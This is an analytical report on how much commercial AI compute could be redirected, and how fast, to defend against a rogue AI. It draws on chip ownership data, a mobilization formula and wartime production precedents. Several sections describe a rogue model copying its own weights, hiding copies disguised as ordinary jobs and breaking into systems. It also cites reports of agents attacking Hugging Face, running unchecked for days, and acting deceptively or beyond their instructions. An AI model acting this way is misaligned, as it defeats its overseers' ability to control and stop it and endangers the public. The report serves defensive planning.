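# From commercial AI compute to defensive compute in a crisis: how much could be redirected against a rogue AI, and how fast

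## AI compute, its owners and the rogue AI scenario

Compute is the capacity to run artificial intelligence calculations. A small number of large companies own most of the specialized chips that provide it, and they keep those chips busy with commercial work such as answering chatbot queries, ranking advertisements and training new models. If an AI system escaped human control, companies and governments might want to use this capacity against it. Somebody would need the authority to direct the chips, the commercial work would have to be interrupted, the chips would have to be able to run the defensive software, and people with suitable models would have to be ready to use them.

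This report distinguishes three quantities. Nominal compute is all the compute that law-abiding owners hold, whatever its current use. Mobilizable compute is the part that could be redirected to defense by a stated time, so its size depends on the time chosen. Applied compute is the compute doing useful defensive work at a given moment. Published statistics on AI hardware nearly always concern nominal compute.

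### Chips, models and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip designed to do the many parallel calculations that AI models require. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the world's AI hardware from company filings, analysts' reports, satellite images and permits. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI has to estimate them, and most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it.

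A single accelerator cannot do much with a large model. Operators therefore connect many accelerators, sometimes hundreds of thousands, over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on one job.

The model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a cluster repeatedly runs the model on vast amounts of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations. Inference is the use of the finished model. An operator loads a copy of the weights onto accelerators, and the model responds to each prompt with an answer or an action. A typical chatbot response takes about 100 trillion calculations. Training a large model usually occupies one tightly connected cluster for weeks, whereas inference consists of separate requests that smaller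 groups of chips in different places can handle. Anyone who has the weights file and enough chips can run the model.

### Three ways of counting

Analysts measure compute in chips, operations per second or electrical power. Chip counts alone are a poor measure because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, equal about 2.3 million H100e.

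OpenAI's fleet can be expressed in all three units. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. A modern accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and servers, networks and cooling roughly double the power needed, so 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 950,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) more carefully estimates the fleet at 1.74 million H100e, which implies that the average chip is equivalent to 1.8 H100s. This is plausible, since newer Nvidia chips made up most of the fleet by then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the whole fleet can perform about 3.4 × 10^21 operations a second.

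At that rate OpenAI could finish a 10^26-calculation training run in about eight hours. Actual frontier training runs take longer because real performance falls short of the specified rate and no company gives its whole fleet to one run.

Operations per second also leave out memory and the links between chips, both of which limit inference. After accounting for these, Epoch AI found in the November 2026 entry of *AI chips* that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. Much defensive work would be agentic inference, so an H100e total may understate how fast useful capacity is growing.

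### The world stock and who owns it

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chip companies had sold AI compute equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e) by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was about the same, but only by coincidence, because strong new chips offset weak old ones. If chips take three months from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were operating by then, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. So between a fifth and two fifths of the compute sold could not yet have been used.

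The stock of AI compute grows so fast that any figure is outdated within months. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought it would likely double or triple over the year, which would bring the total sold to between 40 and 60 million H100e by December. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

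Epoch AI calculates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest US hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers). Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, some 5 million H100e, most of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had roughly a tenth. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

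The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. It also counts compute by owner, not by location. Using customs records, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

A growing share of AI compute is in a few very large sites. Epoch AI lists these as the five largest. IT power is the power available to the computing hardware alone, excluding cooling.

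| Site | Hardware owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, so a ranking by power can be a misleading guide to compute. The power figures are also rough, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. The higher figure for Colossus 2 is probably a later revision.

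The list of sites is also incomplete, so a government could not rely on it to locate all of the world's accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 data centers with an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, and it has since grown to 99.

### Owner, operator and tenant

The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. At Abilene, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI is the customer. Cloud companies also lease buildings. If a property developer owns the land, building and power connection at such a site, three firms have some control over the same chips. The AI laboratory, as the tenant, decides which programs run, can stop them, and has the model weights. The cloud company owns the chips and usually also operates the data center. It can cut the tenant off, though its contract may forbid that, and it may know little about the jobs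 being run. The developer could switch off the electricity, but it could not provide a government with defensive compute on its own.

Real arrangements are more complicated than this. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center of about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers. Outside investors sometimes hold part of a cluster through a joint venture, and chips that one company owns outright may be collateral for a loan.

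A developer also may not control all the compute that runs its models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers on its own chips. OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not operationally control this compute. Epoch AI thinks it may equal about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and at most half. Instructing OpenAI to free its capacity for defense would not free those chips.

### What the capacity already does

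The five best-supplied US developers accounted for between 38% and 51% of the compute running at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation took. Epoch AI's median estimates are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, a total of 6.1 million. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because neither parent company reports how it divides its chips.

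Much of the remainder is used for work that the public rarely thinks of as AI. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business and the other half to DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements a user sees. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI. Smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly published models, and work in biology, robotics and image generation probably account for much of the rest.

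Frontier laboratories divide their compute mainly between research and serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and development, which includes training, and inference for around a billion users. The research share was higher in 2024. In the three companies that Ostrovsky compares, including OpenAI, the training runs that produced finished models used less than a quarter of research and development compute. Most of that compute went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If that pattern held in 2025, well under an eighth of OpenAI's compute was, on average, used to train models for release.

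Tenants have also contracted for capacity years ahead. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI, and has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. In April 2026, Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, as a supplier. It has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Meta owns more than 2 million H100e but also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the capacity under construction is already assigned to specific tenants. Epoch AI expects the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle to reach 1,925 megawatts in 2028, and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750.

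The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that little capacity was going unsold. However, chips under contract are not always busy, and large sites on average draw only 60–80% of their maximum power. A defender who needs accelerators at short notice will mostly have to take them from someone who has already paid for them.

Fewer companies may come to use most AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of running compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world stock, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A government would then have fewer tenants to negotiate with, but it would depend on a couple of companies, and the escaped model might be one of theirs.

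### The scenario, and what defenders would compute

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers or users. Compute matters for defense in one version of this scenario, which goes roughly as follows. A capable model, working as an agent with access to a company's computers, obtains a copy of its own weights or takes control of machines that already hold them. It then starts more copies on other accelerators. These might be in data centers it has broken into, on cloud accounts it pays for with stolen money, or in its developer's own clusters, disguised as ordinary jobs. The copies divide up tasks and break into further systems. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only partly resembled this. Once the copies have spread this way, switching off one machine removes only one of them.

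Each running copy of the rogue AI occupies enough accelerators to hold its weights, and those accelerators draw power and belong to somebody. If the copies run inside the developer's clusters, the rogue AI is already using some of the compute counted as available to defenders, and the owner may not know which part.

Defenders would use much of their compute for inference. The most obvious use is to find and fix software flaws before the rogue AI exploits them. Many copies of a code-reading model would each take a different part of a program, look for mistakes, test whether an attacker could use them, write repairs and check that the program still works. The copies hardly need to communicate, so the chips could be scattered across many sites. If each chatbot answer takes 100 trillion calculations, a million H100e could in theory produce about 20 million answers a second. Agents use far more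 compute per task than chatbots, so the number of programs under inspection would be much smaller. Repairs also protect nobody until the people who run the software install them.

Intrusion detection is a steadier workload. Models would read records of logins, network traffic and running jobs, and flag patterns that suggest a hidden copy of the rogue AI or a stolen account. They have to keep up with incoming data that is often too sensitive or too large to send far, which favors chips close to the monitored systems.

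Defenders would also want to understand how the rogue AI behaves. If they have the same weights, they can run the model on isolated machines, put it in simulated situations, and record its behavior and internal activations. This could show them how the rogue copies hide or coordinate. They would need enough connected accelerators to hold the whole model, and a guarantee that the isolation works.

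Other models could act as defensive agents on live networks, tracing copies of the rogue AI, cancelling stolen credentials and disconnecting infected machines. They would need inference capacity for as long as the crisis lasts and permission to change systems that belong to other people.

Training a specialized model would require a cluster, unlike inference, which can be scattered across many sites. Defenders might train an existing model further on examples of the rogue AI's behavior, so that the model recognizes the rogue AI's copies more reliably or repairs a certain type of software better. A modest adjustment might take a small cluster a few hours or days, while training a new frontier model would occupy one of the largest clusters for weeks. Neither could start until defenders had collected enough examples.

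## The argument that defenders win on compute, and its premises

The argument that defenders could beat a rogue AI with superior compute takes up only a few sentences of *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American policy research organization. Vermeer considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that threatens both human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. He looks for responses that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach, which excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data center.

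Two of the three responses Vermeer examines would also damage the defenders' computing. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the machines inside them, other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike, and the pulse could cripple computers that people needed to fight the rogue AI. The second response is to shut down the internet. That might stop the rogue AI from spreading, but people would still have to remove the existing copies, and they would have to organize that work without the internet.

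The third response is to use AI tools, which for Vermeer are narrow models with little or no autonomy. He describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. He also describes "hunter/killer AI" that would search infected systems for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need advanced hacking skills, the ability to defeat an opponent that adapts, and reliable human control. He suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because a tool with strict limits on its behavior may lose to an opponent with none.

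Vermeer thinks the hunter/killer AI might win despite the limits on it, because it could have more compute. The rogue AI would have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices" and get past their defenses, while the hunter/killer AI could have whole data centers to itself. His argument assumes "that capability is practically tied to available compute capacity".

He calls AI tools highly speculative, though relatively more likely to work than the other two responses, and warns that they could escape control themselves or contain flaws that the rogue AI could exploit. He gives no figures for the compute on either side. He concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, try to prevent one.

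The argument needs four premises:

1. Law-abiding owners hold far more compute than the rogue AI.
2. They can redirect enough of it in time.
3. The redirected compute will do useful defensive work.
4. More of this work improves the outcome.

### Whether lawful owners hold far more

The ownership figures support the first premise. A rogue AI that seized all of Colossus 1 would have only 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Greater intelligence would not remove its need for hardware. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent AI would be subject to the limits of computation and physics. Those limits don't establish how little hardware it could run on. Small, compressed models run on cheap machines that accelerator statistics leave out, although a rogue AI that had to rely on such models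 would probably be less capable.

The main objection is that the rogue AI may start out on a lawful owner's machines and never need to find compute elsewhere. There is some evidence that agents overstep their instructions. METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

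Even a large takeover would leave lawful owners with most of the chips. If they hold 100 units of compute and the rogue AI seizes 5, they still have 95, or nineteen times as much. But the rogue AI can use all 5 units for its own purposes at once, while nearly all of the 95 are busy with commercial work. The advantage in compute therefore depends on how much each side is actually using for the fight.

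### From nominal to applied compute

Let N be nominal compute and A(t) applied compute at time t. The clock starts when the rogue AI escapes, so any days before somebody notices count against the defenders. Then:

A(t) = N × a(t) × r(t) × f(t) × q(t)

Each of the four shares is a fraction of what remains after the previous step. The table defines the shares and gives an example with invented numbers.

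| Quantity | Meaning | Toy value | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Nominal compute | 100 | 100 |
| a(t) | Share of N that defenders can direct, through the owner's consent or a legal order | 0.5 | 50 |
| r(t) | Share of the directed compute that is free of its previous work | 0.2 | 10 |
| f(t) | Share of the released compute that can run the defensive software | 0.5 | 5 |
| q(t) | Share of the remaining compute that is doing useful defensive work | 0.2 | 1 |

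Mobilizable compute is the compute on chips that are under the defenders' direction, free, and able to run the software. It is the product of the first four quantities, N × a(t) × r(t) × f(t), which is 5 units in the toy case. Applied compute is 1 unit, because the defenders only have enough models, staff and tasks to use a fifth of these chips.

The shares have to be conditional because the same chips may fail at several steps or at none. Suppose that defenders can direct half of all chips, and that owners could easily free 20% of all chips. Defenders could then get anywhere from none to 20% of all chips, depending on how many of the easily freed chips belong to owners they can direct. Multiplying the two shares gives 10%, which is right only if half of the easily freed chips belong to those owners.

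Because the shares are multiplied together, errors in them also compound. An analyst who overestimates each of the four shares by a factor of two will overestimate applied compute by a factor of sixteen. If any share is zero, applied compute is zero, however large N is.

Defenders who apply one unit of compute have ten times as much as a rogue AI with 0.1 units, but half as much as one with 2 units. If the 100 units stood for the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the defenders would be using 200,000 H100e. The weaker rogue AI would have 20,000 and the stronger one 400,000, which is more than all of Colossus 1.

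Optimists can therefore reasonably reply that a small share of the world's compute may be enough for defense, because the total stock is so large. In the toy case, defenders apply only 1% of the compute that lawful owners hold and still have ten times as much as the weaker rogue AI. Applying 0.1% would be enough to match it. Pessimists have to argue that the applied share would be extremely small or that the rogue AI would be large. It isn't enough to show that most chips are busy or hard to redirect.

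They could also argue that a rogue AI may get more out of each unit of compute than defenders do, because an attacker may need to find only one way into a system, while a defender has to close all of them. If each unit of the rogue AI's compute were as effective as ten of the defenders', the one unit that defenders apply would only match a rogue AI with 0.1 units. Nobody has measured this ratio for a rogue AI, and it would probably differ from task to task.

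### Whether they can redirect it in time

The rogue AI's holdings can grow while the defenders organize. Suppose it starts with 0.1 units and doubles its holdings every day. It has 0.8 units after three days and 1.6 after four, so it passes the defenders' single unit during the fourth day and 2 units during the fifth. The weak and the strong rogue AI of the toy case could be the same system a few days apart. Growth this fast could not last, since the rogue AI would run out of machines that were easy to break into, but a few days of it would be enough to overtake the defenders.

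Four days is also how long OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet in the incident that included the attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article by US congressman Ted Lieu. If defenders spend the first four days unaware of the problem, or unsure what they are dealing with, r(t) and q(t) stay close to zero during that time even if the owners are willing to help.

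Defenders might get more warning than this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, and argues that early detection would let people intervene before it does harm. If that is right, companies could begin to prepare their machines while the evidence was still ambiguous. But the paper describes models gradually gaining influence over decisions and over social and economic life. A rogue AI that copies itself between computers could move much faster. A slow start also helps only if somebody recognizes the signs and is willing to act on them by interrupting service to paying customers.

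Once defenders decide to act, the delay depends on whether they can carry out the steps at the same time. Suppose they need three days to obtain authority over the chips, one day to stop the existing jobs, two days to install the defensive software, and four days to assemble staff and agree on tasks. This takes ten days if each step begins only when the previous one ends, but four days, the length of the slowest step, if all four can start at once.

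In practice some steps have to wait for others. An operator cannot load a model onto an accelerator that another customer's job still fills, and may refuse to stop that job without authority. So the first three steps take six days in sequence. Staff can assemble during those six days, so the four days this takes add nothing to the total. Halving the time needed to get authority would cut the total to four and a half days.

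Working in parallel gets compute into use sooner, but it does not make more chips compatible or more owners willing. Preparation before a crisis can both speed up access and increase the amount of compute available. For example, an agreement signed in advance shortens the wait for authority and may increase the number of chips that defenders can direct.

The optimists' other good reply is that an AI laboratory can redirect its own machines without any law. Subject to its contracts, it already controls the jobs on its chips, and it has software that runs on them and engineers who know its models. OpenAI's fleet alone was nearly 9% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. Suppose a slightly smaller laboratory controls 8 of the 100 units. It frees half of them, can run its defensive software on nine tenths of those, and finds useful work for half of what remains. That comes to 1.8 units,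 more than the much broader mobilization in the toy case achieved. The laboratory would also be ready in three days instead of six, because it would not have to wait for authority and its staff would already be in place.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommended that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the machines. The laboratory would then need to give them defensive work, and there seems to be no public record of a laboratory doing so with its own fleet in an emergency.

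The laboratory that the rogue AI came from would know the model best, but it would have to check its own clusters for hidden copies before it could trust them. It might have to shut down many of the machines it was counting on for defense. Other laboratories could act in its place, but they would know less about the model and would be giving up revenue to deal with a competitor's accident.

### Whether the compute will do useful work

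Available accelerators are of little use without a model that defenders can trust to run on them. Vermeer's worry about hunter/killer AI matters most here. If the tool has enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI, people may lose control of the tool, and running thousands of copies would make that loss of control worse.

A similar dispute appears in the online discussion *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. One side, which the discussion attributes to someone called Paul, argues that if people solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), aligned AIs could fight as hard as rogue ones and the outcome would be "a numbers game". The other side replies that this assumes a perfectly aligned AI whose own creations never go rogue. More compute would let defenders run more copies of their AI, but it would not make those copies trustworthy.

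The objection to the third premise is weaker for defensive work other than the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer had in mind. A model that looks for flaws in software can run on an isolated machine and send its fixes to a person or a testing program. A model that reviews login records can work with read-only access. Neither has to move through other people's networks, so defenders could run many copies under tight restrictions.

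More compute may also relieve a shortage of experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage has been the main thing keeping cyber operations from having strategic effects, and that AI will ease it. He is writing about attack, but defenders are short of experts too. If a model can do some of an expert's work, a million accelerators could do far more of it than all the experts any government could hire in a week. The rogue AI would benefit in the same way from whatever compute it had.

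Some of the preparation has to happen before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted a response plan and the ability to analyze AI and cyber threats in place beforehand. The value of q(t) will depend largely on whether models, tools and staff are ready.

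The machines must also be safe from the rogue AI, which could try to steal the defenders' models or tamper with them so that they overlook its copies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that could protect models even from the most capable foreign governments. They would have strictly separated parts, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND recommends them for emergency response, among other uses, and thinks builders could start today with proven technology. An ordinary commercial data center could not add these protections in the few days of a crisis. Defenders might keep their most sensitive models at a few secure sites and give commercial data centers less sensitive work, which would lower f(t) for the most powerful tools.

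### Whether more work improves the outcome

Defensive work can help the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding software flaws may also help malicious actors find and exploit them, and that defensive research may therefore increase the danger. In a crisis, a list of flaws that defenders had found but not yet repaired would be extremely valuable to the rogue AI. More compute would make the list longer, and the people who write, test and install repairs might not keep up.

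Researchers call this problem the offense-defense balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side must invest to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity in 2019 and concluded that when both sides increase their investment, the increase tends to favor attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with some probability, independently of the other. Defenders repair everything they find before the attacker can use it, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable ones (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). The number rises to 25 if each finds 50%, and falls back to 9 if each finds 90%. Extra searching by both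 sides therefore makes the program less safe at first and safer later.

The defenders' advantage in compute matters because they have to search harder than the attacker. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the defenders find 90% of them while the attacker independently finds 10%. The attacker can then expect to find one flaw the defenders missed, which may be enough for a break-in. If the defenders found 99%, the expected number would fall to 0.1, but the last flaws are usually the hardest to find, so each further gain is likely to take more compute than the one before.

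The calculation also assumes that the number of flaws stays the same, but AI may change that too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reviews earlier work predicting that AI will lead to more products, and more complex ones, that need defending, though AI may also help engineers design products with fewer weaknesses.

None of this requires defenders to have an overall advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that asking which side the balance favors is very useful, because the goal either way is to develop technology and policy that push it further toward defense. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether and how AI will shift the balance. The fourth premise likewise depends only on what an additional unit of defensive compute would change. That unit could be worth adding even if attackers kept their advantage, as long as defenders could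 repair flaws faster than the rogue AI learned of them.

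## How long factories took to convert to war and emergency production

The second premise, that owners can redirect enough compute in time, has precedents in manufacturing. The US government turned to car companies for military aircraft in the Second World War and for ventilators in the 2020 emergency. The companies delivered large quantities both times, but it took them months or years.

Much of that time went on conversion, which means retooling a plant to make a different product. Reallocation, which means giving existing output or capacity to a different user, can be much quicker. When France fell in June 1940, Britain took over all the French orders for American aircraft, and the factories could keep building the same planes. But converting a car engine factory to make aircraft engines took around 23 months, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history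 of the US Army Air Forces.

### Detroit, 1940 to 1944

In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year. The aircraft industry could build at most 15,000, but it did not want car companies as competitors. The car companies were having their best years since 1929 and had little interest in aircraft. In December, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that they build 500 fighters a day with capacity he said was idle. The companies answered that only 10 or 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, while labor leaders and the machine tool industry said 50%. By June 1942, about 66% of the tools were doing war work. Owners who do not want to give up their capacity may underestimate how much of it can be converted.

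Reuther made mistakes too. He thought the industry could build the planes without making fewer cars, and he proposed fighters when the main shortage was of bombers.

By early 1941, officials had concluded that no car company would convert its plants unless its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new plants. In May it ordered a 20% cut in car production, to start in August. Until then, the companies stockpiled steel and built cars faster than ever, because the government would measure the cut against the previous twelve months' output. In August the government and the companies agreed to cut production by 43.4% over the year, mainly to save metal and other materials.

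One defense of the car companies, in *Debate; Reuther Plan*, is that the Army and Navy were to blame because they did not order enough to force wholesale conversion. The official history partly supports this. William Knudsen, the car executive who led the government's production effort, hesitated to cut civilian output because existing defense orders could not have employed all the workers the cuts would release.

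The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended most of the resistance to conversion. The government stopped all production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942, and the auto industry had mostly converted by June. But those five months followed a year and a half of planning and construction, and full production came later. None of the new combat aircraft plants authorized after June 1940 had built a plane by Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943.

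Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how long the last stage could take. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941 and finished the first B-24 bomber almost 17 months later, on 10 September 1942, according to the *Chronology* in a University of Chicago Press book on the plant. The plant made 31 planes in January 1943 and 190 in June, according to Sherman in a local newspaper. That August the Army Air Forces confronted Ford about repeatedly missing schedules, and in September the officers in charge of procurement suggested that the government take over the plant's management. Willow Run reached its best-known rate, one bomber every 63 minutes, in March 1944 according to the *Chronology* and in April according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The official history puts the peak in August, at 428 planes. Going by the earliest of these dates, Ford took almost three years to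 get from groundbreaking to peak output.

Other plants took nearly as long. The official history gives these averages:

| Change | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switch an aircraft plant to another type of plane | 28 |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 |
| Convert a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
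| Expand a plant already in production | about 21 |

Converting an engine factory was no faster than building a new one, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new plant took to build. Plants that switched between types of plane did not lose the full 28 months of output, since they usually kept building the old type while they prepared for the new one.

Most of the increase in aircraft output came from plants or extensions built after 1939. Between 1940 and 1944, new assembly plants produced more than 35% of airframes (aircraft without their engines) by weight, and twelve greatly enlarged prewar plants produced more than half. Car companies built over half of the engines, but mostly in new factories. Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State*, marks many of the car industry's 1944 war plants as new construction. The car companies' engineers, managers and production methods were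 therefore often more useful than their existing buildings. In 1941, before the main conversion, more than 56% of the munitions that car companies delivered were vehicles and vehicle parts, which needed little or no retooling.

Economic historians also dispute how efficient the conversion was. Field, in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, mainly because companies had to change their products so suddenly. His paper *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labor and capital used, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds Field's attack on the familiar story of production miracles persuasive.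 Aircraft output could still grow enormously because the government could put more labor and capital into making planes. Field's finding suggests that capacity moved suddenly to unfamiliar work will at first produce less than its size implies.

### Ventilators in 2020

General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator maker, first spoke on 17 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 8 April, the government announced a $489.4 million order for 30,000 ventilators under the Defense Production Act, which required GM to prioritize the order (Connecticut Public, 2020). The companies delivered their first ventilators in mid-April from a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The last of the 30,000 shipped on 31 August, five and a half months after the first call (General Motors, 2020).

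The legal order may have done little to speed this up. Fortune (2020) reported that GM and Ventec said they were already moving as fast as they could, though a White House adviser accused GM of having "dragged its heels for days" before investing.

Ford and General Electric adapted a simple ventilator that its designer, Airon, had been making at a rate of three a day. Ford planned to make 7,200 a week, according to Police Magazine. In mid-April, the Department of Health and Human Services (2020) announced a $336 million contract for 50,000 machines by 13 July. Ford had made fewer than half by that deadline and shipped the last on 28 August. Naughton (2020), in *Ford Ends Ventilator Production After Making 50,000 for U.S*, reports that about a third of the parts had to come from new suppliers.

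Most of the ventilators arrived after the need had passed. In April, when the national stockpile held 10,000, one forecast estimated that 32,000 would be needed at that month's peak. In August, a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald found 95,713 ventilators in the stockpile and only 15,057 handed out. While companies spent months finding suppliers and training workers, doctors had learned to treat many patients without a ventilator. The government had also ordered about twice as many as the worst case required. The same White House adviser defended this, saying that too many ventilators were better than too few. *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, an audit by the health department's inspector general, put the total ordered at about 198,000, for nearly $2.9 billion, and found that officials had not always monitored the contractors properly.

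Meanwhile, states had been reallocating existing ventilators, which could be moved between hospitals without waiting for factories to make more. Hospitals owned an estimated 62,000, and regional sharing networks reduced the need for machines from the federal stockpile.

### What carries over to compute

Redirecting compute mostly means assigning existing chips to different work. An aircraft engine needed different machining from a car engine. Geschelin (1942) counted 93 operations to make a connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine and 25 for a Cadillac's in *Conversion for War*. An accelerator, by contrast, performs much the same arithmetic whether a model is answering a customer or looking for flaws in a program. Engineers can also prepare the defensive software once and copy it to many sites, whereas each factory needed its own machinery. The fall in productivity that Field describes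 should therefore be smaller for the chips, though not necessarily for staff who have never done defensive work.

The factory cases still support several kinds of preparation. The official history estimates that British and French spending on early orders in 1939 and 1940 brought peak US aircraft production forward by as much as a year. Even willing buyers and sellers lost time when they had not agreed on terms. In the summer of 1940, while Congress debated limits on profits and tax relief for new plants, in seven weeks the War Department signed contracts for only 33 of the 4,000 planes that Congress had funded. Agreeing on prices and liability with data center owners before a crisis could avoid a similar delay.

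A list of data centers would not be enough to prepare for a crisis. Before the war, the armed services surveyed some 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked about half for munitions, but they had no right to place orders on that basis, and they planned for far too little demand.

Standard designs also help if they can be changed. Both ventilator teams started from a smaller company's product instead of inventing one. During the war, however, aircraft improved so quickly that freezing the 1940 designs for mass production might have been disastrous. Defenders could standardize how data centers install and run their software while keeping the AI model easy to replace. If the rogue AI's behavior changed, as COVID-19 treatment did, they could load a different model onto the same chips.

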